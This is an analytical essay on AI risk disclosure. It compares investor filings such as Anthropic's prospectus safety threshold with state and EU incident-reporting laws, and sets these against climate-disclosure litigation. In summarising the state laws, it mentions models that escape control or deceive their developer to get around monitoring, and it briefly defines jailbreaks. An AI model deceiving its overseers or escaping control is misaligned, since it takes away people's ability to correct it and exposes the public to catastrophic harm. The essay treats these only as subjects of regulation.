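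The revenue share is the draft's closest equivalent to a Scope 3 figure, and investors could use it immediately, but it measures exposure, not harm. Two recruiters that pay Merrow the same amount add equally to the total, even if one is careful and the other careless. Developers could also count differently, because the list of high-risk uses ends with an open category for anything else that poses elevated risks. A company that gives away its model's weights earns nothing from most uses and could report a share near zero, however dangerous those uses are. Partnership on AI includes the revenue question among its suggestions, not in the ten disclosures themselves, so a company could follow the draft closely without giving a percentage.

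### AI in American company filings

Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), of the Social Science Research Council's AI Disclosures Project, propose compulsory filings in *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*. Their plan copies the SEC's 2023 cybersecurity rules. Under those rules, companies listed in the United States must describe how they manage cyber risk in their annual report, Form 10-K. If they suffer a cyber incident that matters to investors, they must announce it within four business days on Form 8-K, the form for urgent news.

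For AI, the project proposes a standing section in the 10-K on how the company uses AI, who oversees that use, how the company tests and monitors its systems, and what it would do if one failed. The company would also name the outside models, data sources and cloud suppliers it depends on. Standard digital tags would let analysts compare thousands of these sections. A new item on the 8-K would cover AI incidents, such as a model that misprices loans, an outage, an error for which the company must compensate customers, or the sudden loss of access to another company's model.

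A company would have to file only if a change to a model meaningfully affected its operations, customers, legal compliance or results. Strauss and colleagues see this as an advantage over laws that set technical thresholds for dangerous abilities, because judges, investors and legislators already understand business effects. American courts decide whether a possible event is material by weighing its probability against its size. People who study AI risk often reason the same way, but the courts measure size by what matters to an investor. Merrow would probably have to file an 8-K after a two-day outage, but it would have to file one over the 20,000 rejected applicants only if the error affected its own business, for instance if recruiters demanded refunds.

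The project proposes that the SEC explain how existing rules apply to AI before writing new ones, as it did for cybersecurity in 2011, twelve years before the incident rule. According to the project, this preparation is why companies adapted easily to the later requirements, and they now report cyber incidents faster and more comparably. The guidance would suggest internal warning signs that should make a company consider filing, including rising rates of harmful output and of jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards. Safety data would then feed directly into the investor disclosure process, but only as a reason for the company's lawyers to look more closely. Most of the existing 8-K filings on AI that the project examined announced good news.

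The plan had a large gap when the project published it in October 2025, because OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies, which do not file 10-Ks or 8-Ks. The JOBS Act of 2012 had raised the number of shareholders at which a company must start reporting from 500 to 2,000, with a separate limit of 500 for people who do not meet the SEC's tests of wealth or income. The count leaves out employees paid in shares, and an investment vehicle with hundreds of backers counts as one shareholder. The project would count the backers individually and make a company register once it had raised about $1 billion privately or had 250 shareholders. Even without these changes, stock market listings may close part of the gap, since Anthropic filed to go public a year later, but a developer that stays private would still avoid reporting.

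The Omidyar Network helps fund the project, partnered on *From Carbon to Code* and has invested in Anthropic. The agreement between the two proposals is therefore weaker evidence than if unconnected groups had made them.

The SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, which Congress created to give the agency investors' views, made a much shorter proposal. On 4 December 2025 it voted to recommend guidance on AI disclosure. According to The D&O Diary, a blog on the legal liability of company directors, the committee wanted the SEC to have each company say what it means by "artificial intelligence", disclose how its board oversees AI, if it does, and report separately on how it uses AI. Where the effects were material, the company would describe those on its internal operations apart from those on consumers. The SEC's chair and another commissioner spoke against new guidance at the same meeting.

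The blog's writer likes the framework but would add the risks of using AI and the effects on a company when others, such as competitors, suppliers and customers, use it. Shareholders of the discussion site Reddit, for example, sued over harm to the company's business from AI that Google, rather than Reddit, had deployed. These omissions matter even more for an AI developer. Under the committee's wording, Merrow would explain how its own staff use AI and what its products do for consumers, but might not cover how recruiters use its model.

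### A safety threshold in a prospectus

In November 2026 a safety finding reached investors without an AI-specific rule. Anthropic had filed a Form S-1, the document in which a company describes itself before it first sells shares to the public, on 26 October. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Unveils IPO Filing Showing Soaring Sales And AI Risks* (2026) reports that the risks listed in the filing included AI systems acting on their own. Dina's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that they also included an AI catastrophe that no single insurer might be able to cover.

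The finding concerned a threshold in Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. One way to reach the threshold is for AI to speed up research so much that models improve as much in one year as they otherwise would have in two. A substantial part of the speedup must plausibly come from AI rather than from extra staff or computing power, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Anthropic counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects such a doubling.

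*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the filing's paragraph on this subject. In October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had already happened and that it might meet the threshold imminently. On 10 November, it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on the future models it expected and its overall pace, not on what its current models had done. Two days later, Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages.

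This is good evidence for the investor view. Anthropic revised the paragraph twice in fifteen days, and the public learned of an important safety judgement from a document written for people buying shares. American law lets those buyers sue over material misstatements in such a document, which probably encouraged the revisions. Business reporters also read it. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported the new safety text of 2 November alongside the quarter's revenue and losses.

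The filing gave investors Anthropic's conclusion but not the information needed to check it. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access to an unpublished version of an earlier Anthropic risk report. The report put the acceleration below a factor of two, and METR calculated from the unpublished version's figures that it was 1.97. But Anthropic blacked out forecasts for future models in METR's published assessment, saying such details could help other developers move faster. Investors also could not compare Anthropic's judgement with a rival's, because each developer writes its own thresholds. Anthropic issued three new versions of its policy between late April and early July 2026 alone.

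The tone of a prospectus may also discourage candour. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the October filing, Mowshowitz finds that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, treats most problems of controlling AI as ordinary ones, and tries to sound like a normal company. Anthropic is also an unusual issuer because, as a public benefit corporation, it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of others it affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly (Anthropic, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026). An ordinary company with the same finding might have disclosed less.

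Even well-informed shareholders would have limited power to act. Anthropic's co-founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters through a special share, so other shareholders could sell, or pay less for new shares, but could not outvote them on those matters. The threshold also concerns research inside the company, so the filing is a much stronger precedent for telling investors about a developer's own conduct than about harm that customers do with its models.

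### A report for each audience

Critics of the investor view object that investors are the wrong readers, since a government deciding whether to allow the release of a dangerous model does not need an estimate of its maker's borrowing costs. Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) answer in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* that companies should write a different report for each audience, and that the investor report is only one of them. Investors decide where to put money, governments write and enforce rules, civil society groups defend people's rights, and researchers plan work on AI safety. A model's score on a technical test may help a researcher but be useless to a pension fund.

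The two writers also want companies to report formally, on a regular schedule and with the same methods from year to year, unlike in occasional blog posts. One of their examples is Anthropic's threat intelligence report of September 2026, which covers misuse of its models, including work on a surveillance system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards in Mali. Anthropic wrote it for governments, security teams and other developers. An investor standard would require a company to publish such a case only if it could affect the company's prospects.

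Wallace runs the corporate governance work at Partnership on AI, and Allison-Hope consults for it, so they are partly defending its draft. But the draft makes the same division in an annex, where Partnership on AI rates how useful each kind of report is to each kind of reader. It rates SEC filings as a main source for investors, regulators and insurers but of limited use to safety researchers. It rates incident reports as a main source for regulators, business customers, insurers and safety researchers but of limited use to investors.

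Separate reports would answer the objection if companies had to write all of them, but governments would still have to decide which one to require first. Reports for investors have the same head start in AI that they had in climate reporting, where they kept it.

Supporters of the investor view can also argue that large investors care about more than one company's profits. Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns shares in about 7,200 companies. If a developer's model helped criminals shut down a payment network, the fund would lose money on banks and shops as well as on the developer, so it has a financial reason to want the risk reported. The ISSB's test covers only the reporting company's own finances, so a developer could apply it correctly and still leave out most of the loss that its largest shareholders would suffer.

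## The view that AI reports should serve governments and the public

Those who want AI reports written for governments and the public are concerned with people who could be harmed but have no stake in the developer. Norway's fund has a financial reason to worry about an attack on a payment network, but most of the people left unable to pay for food would own no shares. If someone uses a model to make a nerve agent and releases it in a railway station, the passengers have no contract with the developer and had no chance to judge its model beforehand. Shareholders could sell their shares, but that would not take the model off the market. A government can warn hospitals, demand changes or go to court.

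The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) makes developers of the most powerful models report on catastrophic risk, and it separates harm to the public from losses to investors. It treats more than $1 billion in property damage from a single incident as catastrophic but excludes any loss in share value, and New York and Illinois have copied the exclusion. If a developer's service failed for a week and its market value fell by $20 billion, investors would need to know at once, but none of that loss would count under SB 53. A model that gave expert help to a poisoner would count if more than 50 people could die or suffer serious injuries, even if the developer's share price never moved.

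### The case from climate reporting

GRI makes the equivalent argument about climate and other effects on the world. Sustainability Online's *Global Reporting Initiative calls for 'seamless' global sustainability reporting system* (2026) describes a briefing that GRI published in December 2026 on why companies should report under both the impact test and the financial test. Susanne Stormer of GRI argues that impact reporting holds companies accountable for what they do to people and the environment and helps identify emerging and systemic risks.

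The early-warning argument is easier to make to investors, because harm to others today may become a cost to the company later. It is weaker for the worst AI harms. A single misuse of a model could do enormous damage without years of smaller harms before it, and could bankrupt the developer on the day its investors first heard of the problem. The early signs would be test results and near misses, which cost the company little and may never seem material to an investor. The accountability argument applies whether or not the company later bears a cost, so the case for reporting AI risks to governments and the public depends mostly on it.

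GRI also argues that companies can serve both audiences. According to its briefing, 75% of companies that use its standards also disclose financially material sustainability information, and 80% of those reporting under the ISSB's standards refer to GRI. GRI adds that the EU, China and India are all pursuing compulsory systems that cover both tests. GRI has an interest in this conclusion, and a company can refer to a standard without following much of it. Still, judging by these figures, large companies seem able to write for both investors and everyone else.

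### What governments would do with the reports

Kolt and colleagues applied the argument to AI in 2024. They expect reporting to raise awareness of risks mainly through accounts of failure, which matter more for AI than for most products because the abilities of new models are hard to predict. Safety practice would improve because developers could respond to a rival's discovery by changing their own thresholds, emergency plans or customer checks. Outside experts could also check developers' claims, which would make carelessness harder to hide. Officials could also act on the reports. If a developer reported that a model had gained a new ability in biology, for example, government specialists could propose further tests.

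Proponents of this view want much of the reporting to cover what happens after a model's release. Developers would report near misses and incidents in which a system killed or seriously injured someone, damaged critical infrastructure or harmed the environment. They would also keep assessing a model's risks once people were using it. They would tell only governments where customers use a model, for which tasks and how much. In biosecurity, developers would keep records of who had access to risky abilities and who had broken the rules on use.

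Kolt and colleagues acknowledge that a developer that reports an accident may damage its reputation and help people sue it, and that a legal duty to disclose test results may discourage some developers from testing rigorously. Their remedies include removing the developer's name from reports that go to rivals, legally protecting companies that report in good faith ("safe harbours"), and letting developers see others' reports only if they contribute their own. Governments would need secure systems and technical staff. Three of the ten authors worked on the paper at Google DeepMind, so the proposal probably reflects what people inside a developer thought workable as well as what regulators might want.

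When the paper came out, the main American reporting duty came from an executive order by President Biden, which covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. State legislatures then took up AI reporting and used the same threshold.

### Three states, one template

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025 and described it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model above the 10²⁶ threshold. Most of its duties fall on large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

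A large developer must publish a safety framework that covers ten subjects, including its thresholds for dangerous abilities, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators and its response to incidents. It must review the framework every year and, within 30 days of a material change, publish the new version and the reasons for the change. When it releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a transparency report that gives the model's intended uses and restrictions and summarises the risk assessments and their results. An existing system card is sufficient if it contains all this.

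Other reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. A large developer must send a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models inside the company, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Every frontier developer, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

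Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of New York's law in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations without enough detail, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature replaced the text with one close to California's. The final version, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers to report an incident within 72 hours of knowing enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. It also requires large developers to register, name their main owners and share the cost of running the office that supervises them.

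That office is part of New York's Department of Financial Services, so the state has partly done what Firger advised by working through a financial regulator. The reports this regulator receives, however, will cover the risk of mass casualties rather than financial returns. By mid-November 2026 the office had opened registration and the state's attorney general had announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

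Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Like New York's law, it gives developers 72 hours to report incidents. The reports go to both the state's emergency agency and its attorney general. Developers must also provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, which should make them easier to check and compare, and have an independent audit every year. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), most of the law applies from 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit requirements start a year later.

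### The European duties

The European Union's AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission could start enforcing its rules for them in August 2026. These developers must publish a summary of the content they trained on and give companies that build on their models enough information to understand what the models can and cannot do. They must also keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. This documentation includes the energy used in training, the Act's closest equivalent to climate disclosure. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements.

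The Act adds duties for models with "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, poses such risk, whatever its developer's revenue. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect them against theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay.

The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out steps for meeting these duties. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must show the Commission another way of complying. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to sign, and Meta refused. Under the Code's chapter on safety and security, developers write a framework and give the AI Office a report on each model by the time they release it. They publish only summaries, and only where these are needed to deal with the risks. A researcher outside government may therefore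 learn more from a developer's Californian filings than from its European ones, though the AI Office will probably learn more than any American state.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU, AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | As in California | As in California | Developers of general-purpose models; more duties for models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
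| To whom | Public; Office of Emergency Services | Public; office in the Department of Financial Services | Public; emergency agency; attorney general | AI Office; national authorities where appropriate; companies building on the model; public for some summaries |
| What | Framework, release report, internal-use summaries, incidents | As in California, plus registration | As in New York, plus audit report | Technical documentation, training summary, framework, model report, incidents |
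| Deadline for incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
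| Harm after release | Report critical safety incidents on discovery | As in California; office may add duties after an incident | As in California | Report serious incidents; under the Code, also monitor use and look for incidents |

The penalties differ more than anything else in the table. A developer with $20 billion in revenue could face a European fine of up to $600 million, but California could fine it at most $1 million per violation. The American fines are small even for the smallest company that counts as large, since $1 million is 0.2% of its annual revenue.

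They don't apply to developers with less than $500 million in revenue. Merrow, the invented developer with $400 million in revenue, would have to report a critical safety incident in all three states if it had trained a model above the threshold. But the fines for failing to report apply only to large developers, so Merrow wouldn't be fined if it didn't report. In the EU, Merrow would have the full set of duties for the same model.

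### Where the duties stop

Most of these documents describe the model and the company rather than what happens to other people. A framework sets out how a developer intends to test its models. The American release report records the results on the day of release, and a developer need not publish another until it releases a new model or substantially modifies the old one, even if customers find a dangerous use for the model eight months later. The summaries of internal use cover the developer's own staff and systems, not its customers.

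Incident reporting is the main American duty that goes beyond the developer's own testing, and it covers only extreme events. All three states use the same four categories of critical safety incident. The first is harm from a catastrophic risk coming true, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, through a weapon, a crime or attack that a model commits unsupervised, or a model that escapes control. The second and third are deaths or injuries after someone tampers with or steals a model's weights, and deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

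If a model left an allergy out of a patient's summary and the patient died after a nurse gave the wrong drug, no state would require a report, because only one person died and nobody lost control of the model. No state would require one if a gang used a model to defraud pensioners by posing as their bank, since people direct the fraud and the losses are far below $1 billion. Every state would require a report if an AI agent that a customer had left unsupervised destroyed $2 billion of another company's equipment in a cyberattack.

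European law would probably cover the patient's death, because the AI Act counts a single death as a serious incident. It also counts serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Developers that sign the Code have two days to report a disruption of infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for the rest. Merrow's 20,000 wrongly rejected applicants might also qualify, if the errors amounted to unlawful discrimination. California's definition is broader in one respect, because a model that deceives its developer can be a critical safety incident before it harms anyone, while the European definition generally requires harm.

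A developer also has to learn of an incident before it can report it. Under the state laws, the reporting deadline runs from when a developer discovers an incident or has reason to believe one has occurred, but none of these laws requires customers to tell the developer what they see. A developer's framework must explain how it identifies incidents, but the developer chooses the method. The Code goes further by requiring signatories to look for incidents in sources such as news reports, police reports and social media, and to make it easier for users and companies that build on the model to report them. None of the state laws requires Kolt and colleagues' statistics on how customers use a model.

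The states let members of the public report incidents, but officials are required to review only the reports from developers. New York lets a developer argue that someone else caused the harm, and all three exclude harm done with other software if the model did not materially contribute. Both provisions are reasonable, but they will make many downstream cases hard to classify within 72 hours.

The public will see very little of the incident reports. All three states exempt them from freedom of information requests and promise only annual reports with anonymised totals, due from January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. So few companies are above the threshold that officials may find it hard to publish anything useful without revealing which company they mean. Secrecy partly addresses Kolt and colleagues' worry about reputation, and New York and Illinois also rule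 out private lawsuits under their laws. But no state gives developers a safe harbour from lawsuits under other laws.

The American laws follow this view about who should read the reports but adopt only a narrow part of the impact test. EFRAG's standards would have companies consider the villager's illness and the rejected applicant, while SB 53 sets its casualty threshold at more than 50 people. Legislators presumably drew the line there because government involvement is least disputed for catastrophes, and because a rule covering every harm would have brought in far more reports than a new office could read.

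### A common form without checks

The closest thing to an international AI report is voluntary. In 2023 the G7 agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI under the Hiroshima AI Process, and in February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) launched a reporting framework for it. Organisations answer the same seven-part questionnaire on subjects such as how they identify risks, protect their systems, label AI-made content and govern themselves. The OECD publishes the answers side by side on its website. The first twenty organisations to report, in April 2025, included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

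The OECD's reporting framework for AI developers is roughly where climate disclosure stood with the TCFD. Companies answer publicly under common headings, and mostly describe their processes. The OECD does not check whether the answers are true, nobody can fine an organisation for a vague one, and a developer with something to hide can decline to take part. A company asked how it handles incidents may describe its reporting channel well without saying how many people used it. The framework puts answers in a common order, which the binding laws do not, so it could be useful to a government that wanted to write a single form.

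### The multiplicity problem

Critics of the AI laws see a return of the overlap that the ISSB was founded to end. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) describe the Illinois law as adding to "an emerging patchwork" in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Pozza, Scott and White (2026), in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, see New York's 72-hour deadline as a marked departure from California's 15 days that makes New York another state with its own standard. In October 2026 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a further framework, under which companies would tell the federal government how they use AI to develop new models (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). The Trump administration wants one federal standard to replace the states' rules.

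This objection is a serious problem for a view that depends on governments, because each government writes its own law. The ISSB only had to merge private organisations, which isn't possible with the governments of California and the EU.

Supporters can reply that the states have converged faster than the climate frameworks did. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds the same core template in all three laws, and DLA Piper (2026) sees a national standard emerging in practice. The texts support both readings, since they define catastrophic risk, critical safety incident and large frontier developer in almost the same words. A developer can publish one framework and one system card for all three states, and can meet the different deadlines by always reporting within 72 hours. The extra cost comes mainly from the registration, the Illinois audit and the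 separate filings, and it is small for a company with $500 million in revenue.

California and New York may also accept an equivalent federal requirement in place of their own incident reports, though developers would still have to send New York a copy. Illinois would accept an equivalent federal rule in place of its entire law, provided the rule also required independent audits. Under another bill in the Illinois General Assembly, a developer with a similar safety protocol could satisfy part of the bill by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under the EU's AI Act. This resembles the passporting that regulators have discussed for the ISSB's standards.

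Each state will hold its own confidential file on what may be the same incident, which is a problem for the officials who read the reports. Narayan (2026) proposes in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states exchange the files securely through a platform that financial regulators already use. Sharing the files would help officials more than merging the laws would, at least until the EU and the states agree on what counts as an incident.

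The reply's weaker point is that these laws share headings but not measurements. Every large developer must publish its thresholds for dangerous abilities, but each sets its own, without a common unit. A single federal law with the same ten subjects would spare developers some paperwork, but officials still could not compare the reports.

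## The view that existing law is enough

Opponents of new reporting laws would deal with overlapping rules by writing fewer of them. American securities law already requires listed companies to report what matters to investors and punishes those that deceive them. The opponents think it can handle climate change and AI as it has handled earlier business risks. Some also argue that compulsory reports on contested subjects violate the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make people speak. The SEC's current leadership supports the argument that existing law is enough, and the First Amendment argument has already stopped parts of California's climate laws.

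### The general duty to report

A listed American company must describe the main risks to an investment in it. Its annual report must also include a section called management's discussion and analysis, explaining the trends and uncertainties that are likely to affect its results. Neither requirement mentions storms or language models, but if investors would care, a hotel chain must disclose that it expects storms to close a tenth of its rooms every autumn, and a lender must disclose that its AI model has started to misprice loans. Whatever a company says about either subject must not be misleading.

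These duties would remain if the SEC rescinded its climate rule. Venable's *SEC Proposes to Rescind Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) advises companies that material climate matters may still belong in their risk factors, management discussion or account of legal proceedings. Supporters of this view can also point to Anthropic's prospectus, in which the company disclosed its safety threshold although no AI rule required it to.

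### The SEC's case against a climate rule

The SEC proposed rescinding its climate rule in May 2026 mainly on the ground that the rule exceeds the powers Congress gave the agency. According to Venable, the SEC also supports repeal on policy grounds. The Washington Examiner's *SEC proposes rolling back controversial Biden climate disclosure rules* (2026) quotes the SEC's general position that disclosure duties should follow materiality and "avoid the practical effect of dictating corporate behavior".

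The main objection is that a rule requiring every company to count its emissions may be meant to inform investors, but it also puts pressure on companies to emit less, and the SEC does not regulate pollution. An SEC statement reproduced in Goodwin's *SEC Proposes to Rescind the Climate-Related Disclosure Rules* (2026) argues that Congress would have told the agency to regulate emissions if it had wanted that. In the same document, Commissioner Hester Peirce defends a "merit-neutral" framework, in which the regulator makes a company tell investors about its business without nudging it towards better conduct.

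The other reason is cost. When the SEC adopted the rule in 2024, it estimated that compliance would cost a company from less than $197,000 to more than $739,000 a year, averaged over the first ten years. The higher figure is less than 0.1% of revenue for a company with $1 billion in revenue, while the lower figure is about 0.4% for a company with $50 million. The rule partly addressed this difference in burden by exempting smaller companies from reporting emissions.

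The argument about authority is the strongest legally, but it concerns only who may write the rule. If the SEC is right that it lacks authority, Congress could still pass the same requirements, and so could a state, as California did.

### The same argument about AI

Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, and Peirce opposed the Investor Advisory Committee's recommendation of AI guidance in December 2025. Atkins argued that the general rules already let companies tell investors how AI affects their results, risks and business model, and that the agency should resist writing detailed requirements for each new development.

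The argument that existing law is enough is in some ways stronger for AI than for climate, because emissions have an agreed definition and AI does not. This is why the committee wanted each company to supply its own definition of AI. If one supermarket counted its stock-ordering software as AI and a rival counted only chatbots, both would pay to produce a section on AI, but an investor still could not compare the two.

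Specific rules also encourage boilerplate. If a form has a heading for AI, the supermarket's lawyers will put something under it, probably that AI may not perform as expected and that regulation may change. Under the general duty they could have left the subject out, so investors would have learned something from seeing it in a report. When the Supreme Court defined materiality in *TSC Industries v. Northway* in 1976, it worried that a very low threshold would lead companies to bury shareholders in trivial information.

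### What the general duty leaves out

Large pension managers want a specific climate rule because they need to compare companies. CalPERS, the biggest public pension fund in the United States, backed the SEC's rule when the agency proposed it in 2022. If one electricity company reports that floods threaten its coastal plants and another with similar plants does not mention floods, the fund can't tell whether the second company is safer or has a different view of what is material.

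The SEC has already tried relying on the general duty for climate. In 2010 it published guidance on how its existing rules applied to climate change. In 2022 it concluded that the resulting disclosures were inconsistent and hard to compare, and it proposed the rule that it now wants to rescind. The SEC reversed its view after its leadership changed, so neither position settles whether the general duty is enough, but opponents of the rule have to explain why that duty would work better now.

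Companies are also hard to punish for staying silent. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), investors sued a company for not warning them that a new international limit on sulphur in ships' fuel threatened its subsidiary's business of storing heavy fuel oil. The Supreme Court ruled that investors cannot sue over an omission under the main antifraud rule unless it made one of the company's statements misleading. The SEC can still act against a company that leaves out something its rules require. People who buy shares in a public offering also have wider rights to sue, which is one reason companies tend to be more candid in a prospectus than in an annual report.

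If Merrow, the invented developer, listed its shares and said nothing about the 20,000 job applicants its model wrongly rejected, investors would have no misleading statement to sue over. Other laws, such as those against discrimination at work, might help the applicants, but only the ones who learned of the error.

### When a required report becomes compelled speech

The constitutional argument goes further than the SEC's, because it would stop state legislatures and Congress as well as regulators. A court reviewing a reporting law first decides what kind of speech the law requires. That decision often settles the case because it determines which test the court applies, and the government has much more to prove under some tests than under others.

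The easiest test for a government to pass comes from *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about a lawyer who advertised that clients would owe no fee if they lost. Ohio wanted such advertisements to add that a losing client might still owe court costs. The Court held that a state may make a seller add factual and uncontroversial information of this kind if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unduly burdensome. Later courts have accepted aims other than preventing deception.

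Other commercial speech, which roughly means speech connected with a sale, gets "intermediate scrutiny". The government must have a substantial interest, and the law must directly advance it without restricting much more speech than necessary. Most other compelled speech gets "strict scrutiny". The government must have a compelling interest and choose the least restrictive way of serving it, and few laws meet this test.

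Drug prices are an example of commercial facts. An Oregon law makes drug companies report on their prices. In *Pharm. Research & Mfrs. of Am. v. Stolfi* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, classed these reports as commercial speech because they contain economic information about particular products on the market.

A dispute over minerals shows how a factual report can turn into an opinion. In 2010 Congress told the SEC to make companies investigate whether their products contained minerals that financed armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of the Congo. An appeals court in Washington left most of the resulting rule in place. But it struck down the requirement that some companies say their products had not been found to be "DRC conflict free", because it thought the label made them accept moral responsibility for a war.

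### California's climate laws in court

Governor Newsom signed two climate laws in October 2023. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in revenue that do business in California to report their emissions. SB 261 requires those with more than $500 million to publish a report every two years on their climate-related financial risks, using the TCFD's framework or an equivalent. The Ninth Circuit estimated that SB 253 covers about 1,971 companies and SB 261 about 2,675 (The Dispute Index, *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit*, 2026). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 253, also wrote SB 53, the state's law on frontier AI.

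The US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, sued over California's climate disclosure laws in 2024 with the American Farm Bureau Federation and several Californian groups. In August 2025 Judge Otis Wright refused to block either law while the case continued, because he thought both regulated commercial speech. In its *Opening Brief Chamber v. Randolph C.D. Cal* (2025), the Chamber argued to the Ninth Circuit that he should have applied strict scrutiny. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Enforcement of California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261* (2025), the Chamber argued that investors' "curiosity" cannot justify compelled speech, and that California had no proof that the laws would cut emissions or that companies were widely deceiving the public.

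On 18 November 2025 the Ninth Circuit, without giving reasons, paused SB 261 until it could decide the appeal and left SB 253 in force. The Chamber then withdrew an emergency request to the Supreme Court to block both laws, according to Dechert's *Ninth Circuit Enjoins Enforcement of Climate-Related Financial Risk Act Disclosure Obligation* (2025). CalChamber (2025), California's chamber of commerce and one of the plaintiffs, said that without the pause companies would have had to engage in "speech that can't be undone".

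At the hearing in January 2026, the judges looked for a line between standardised data and the narrative disclosures that SB 261 can require, according to FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument* (2026). On 9 November, a divided panel drew that line, letting California require disclosure of Scope 1 and 2 emissions but finding that the Scope 3 requirement and the whole of SB 261 probably violate the First Amendment.

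According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the Ninth Circuit majority treated Scope 1 and 2 figures as commercial speech because they are facts about a company's own operations that bear on whether people invest in it. The majority compared them to "product warnings in capital markets". It accepted that California has a substantial interest in informing investors and in cutting emissions, and it relied on studies that found emissions fell by 7% to 8% under compulsory Scope 1 and 2 reporting. Opponents might see this as confirming their complaint, since California defended a disclosure law partly as a way to change what companies do.

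California's Scope 3 reporting requirement failed in the Ninth Circuit because the emissions come from outside the reporting company. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that the majority saw the figures as too far removed from a company's own business to count as commercial speech, so it applied strict scrutiny. Companies would have to collect the data from suppliers and others or estimate it from industry averages, and the court thought neither method accurate enough to justify compelling disclosure. California also had no evidence that Scope 3 reporting cuts emissions.

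The outcome depended largely on the level of scrutiny the court applied. Business groups suggested that California could estimate companies' emissions itself. The court rejected this as an objection to the Scope 1 and 2 rules, because intermediate scrutiny does not require the least restrictive method, but accepted it as a reason against the Scope 3 rules, because strict scrutiny does.

SB 261 failed for another reason. It requires companies to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputation, and to judge how climate change should influence their plans. The majority saw these as value-laden judgements on a contested subject, made within a framework the state had prescribed. The framework came from the TCFD, and more than 1,000 companies had followed its recommendations voluntarily without raising a constitutional problem. A compulsory "AI TCFD" in an American state could face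 the same objection, especially to its strategy pillar.

The court's distinction between facts and judgements is less clear than it looks, however. Federal securities law has long required companies to predict trends and describe risks, and few lawyers think that unconstitutional. The difference may be that those statements accompany the sale of shares to the public, whereas California's laws also cover private companies.

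The ruling is provisional and decides only whether California may enforce the laws while the case continues. The trial court must still rule on whether the Scope 3 requirement can be removed without invalidating the rest of SB 253. WilmerHale expected one side to seek further review and put the usual deadline for requesting a rehearing at around 23 November.

ExxonMobil separately sued over both laws in October 2025. It argues that they would force it to use accounting and reporting frameworks it disagrees with because they put disproportionate blame on large companies regardless of efficiency, and that federal securities law overrides SB 261. The Ninth Circuit's ruling weakens the first argument for Scope 1 and 2, since the majority found that companies reporting these figures don't have to "attribute culpability" or endorse the state's climate policy. The ruling strengthens Exxon's position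 on the rest.

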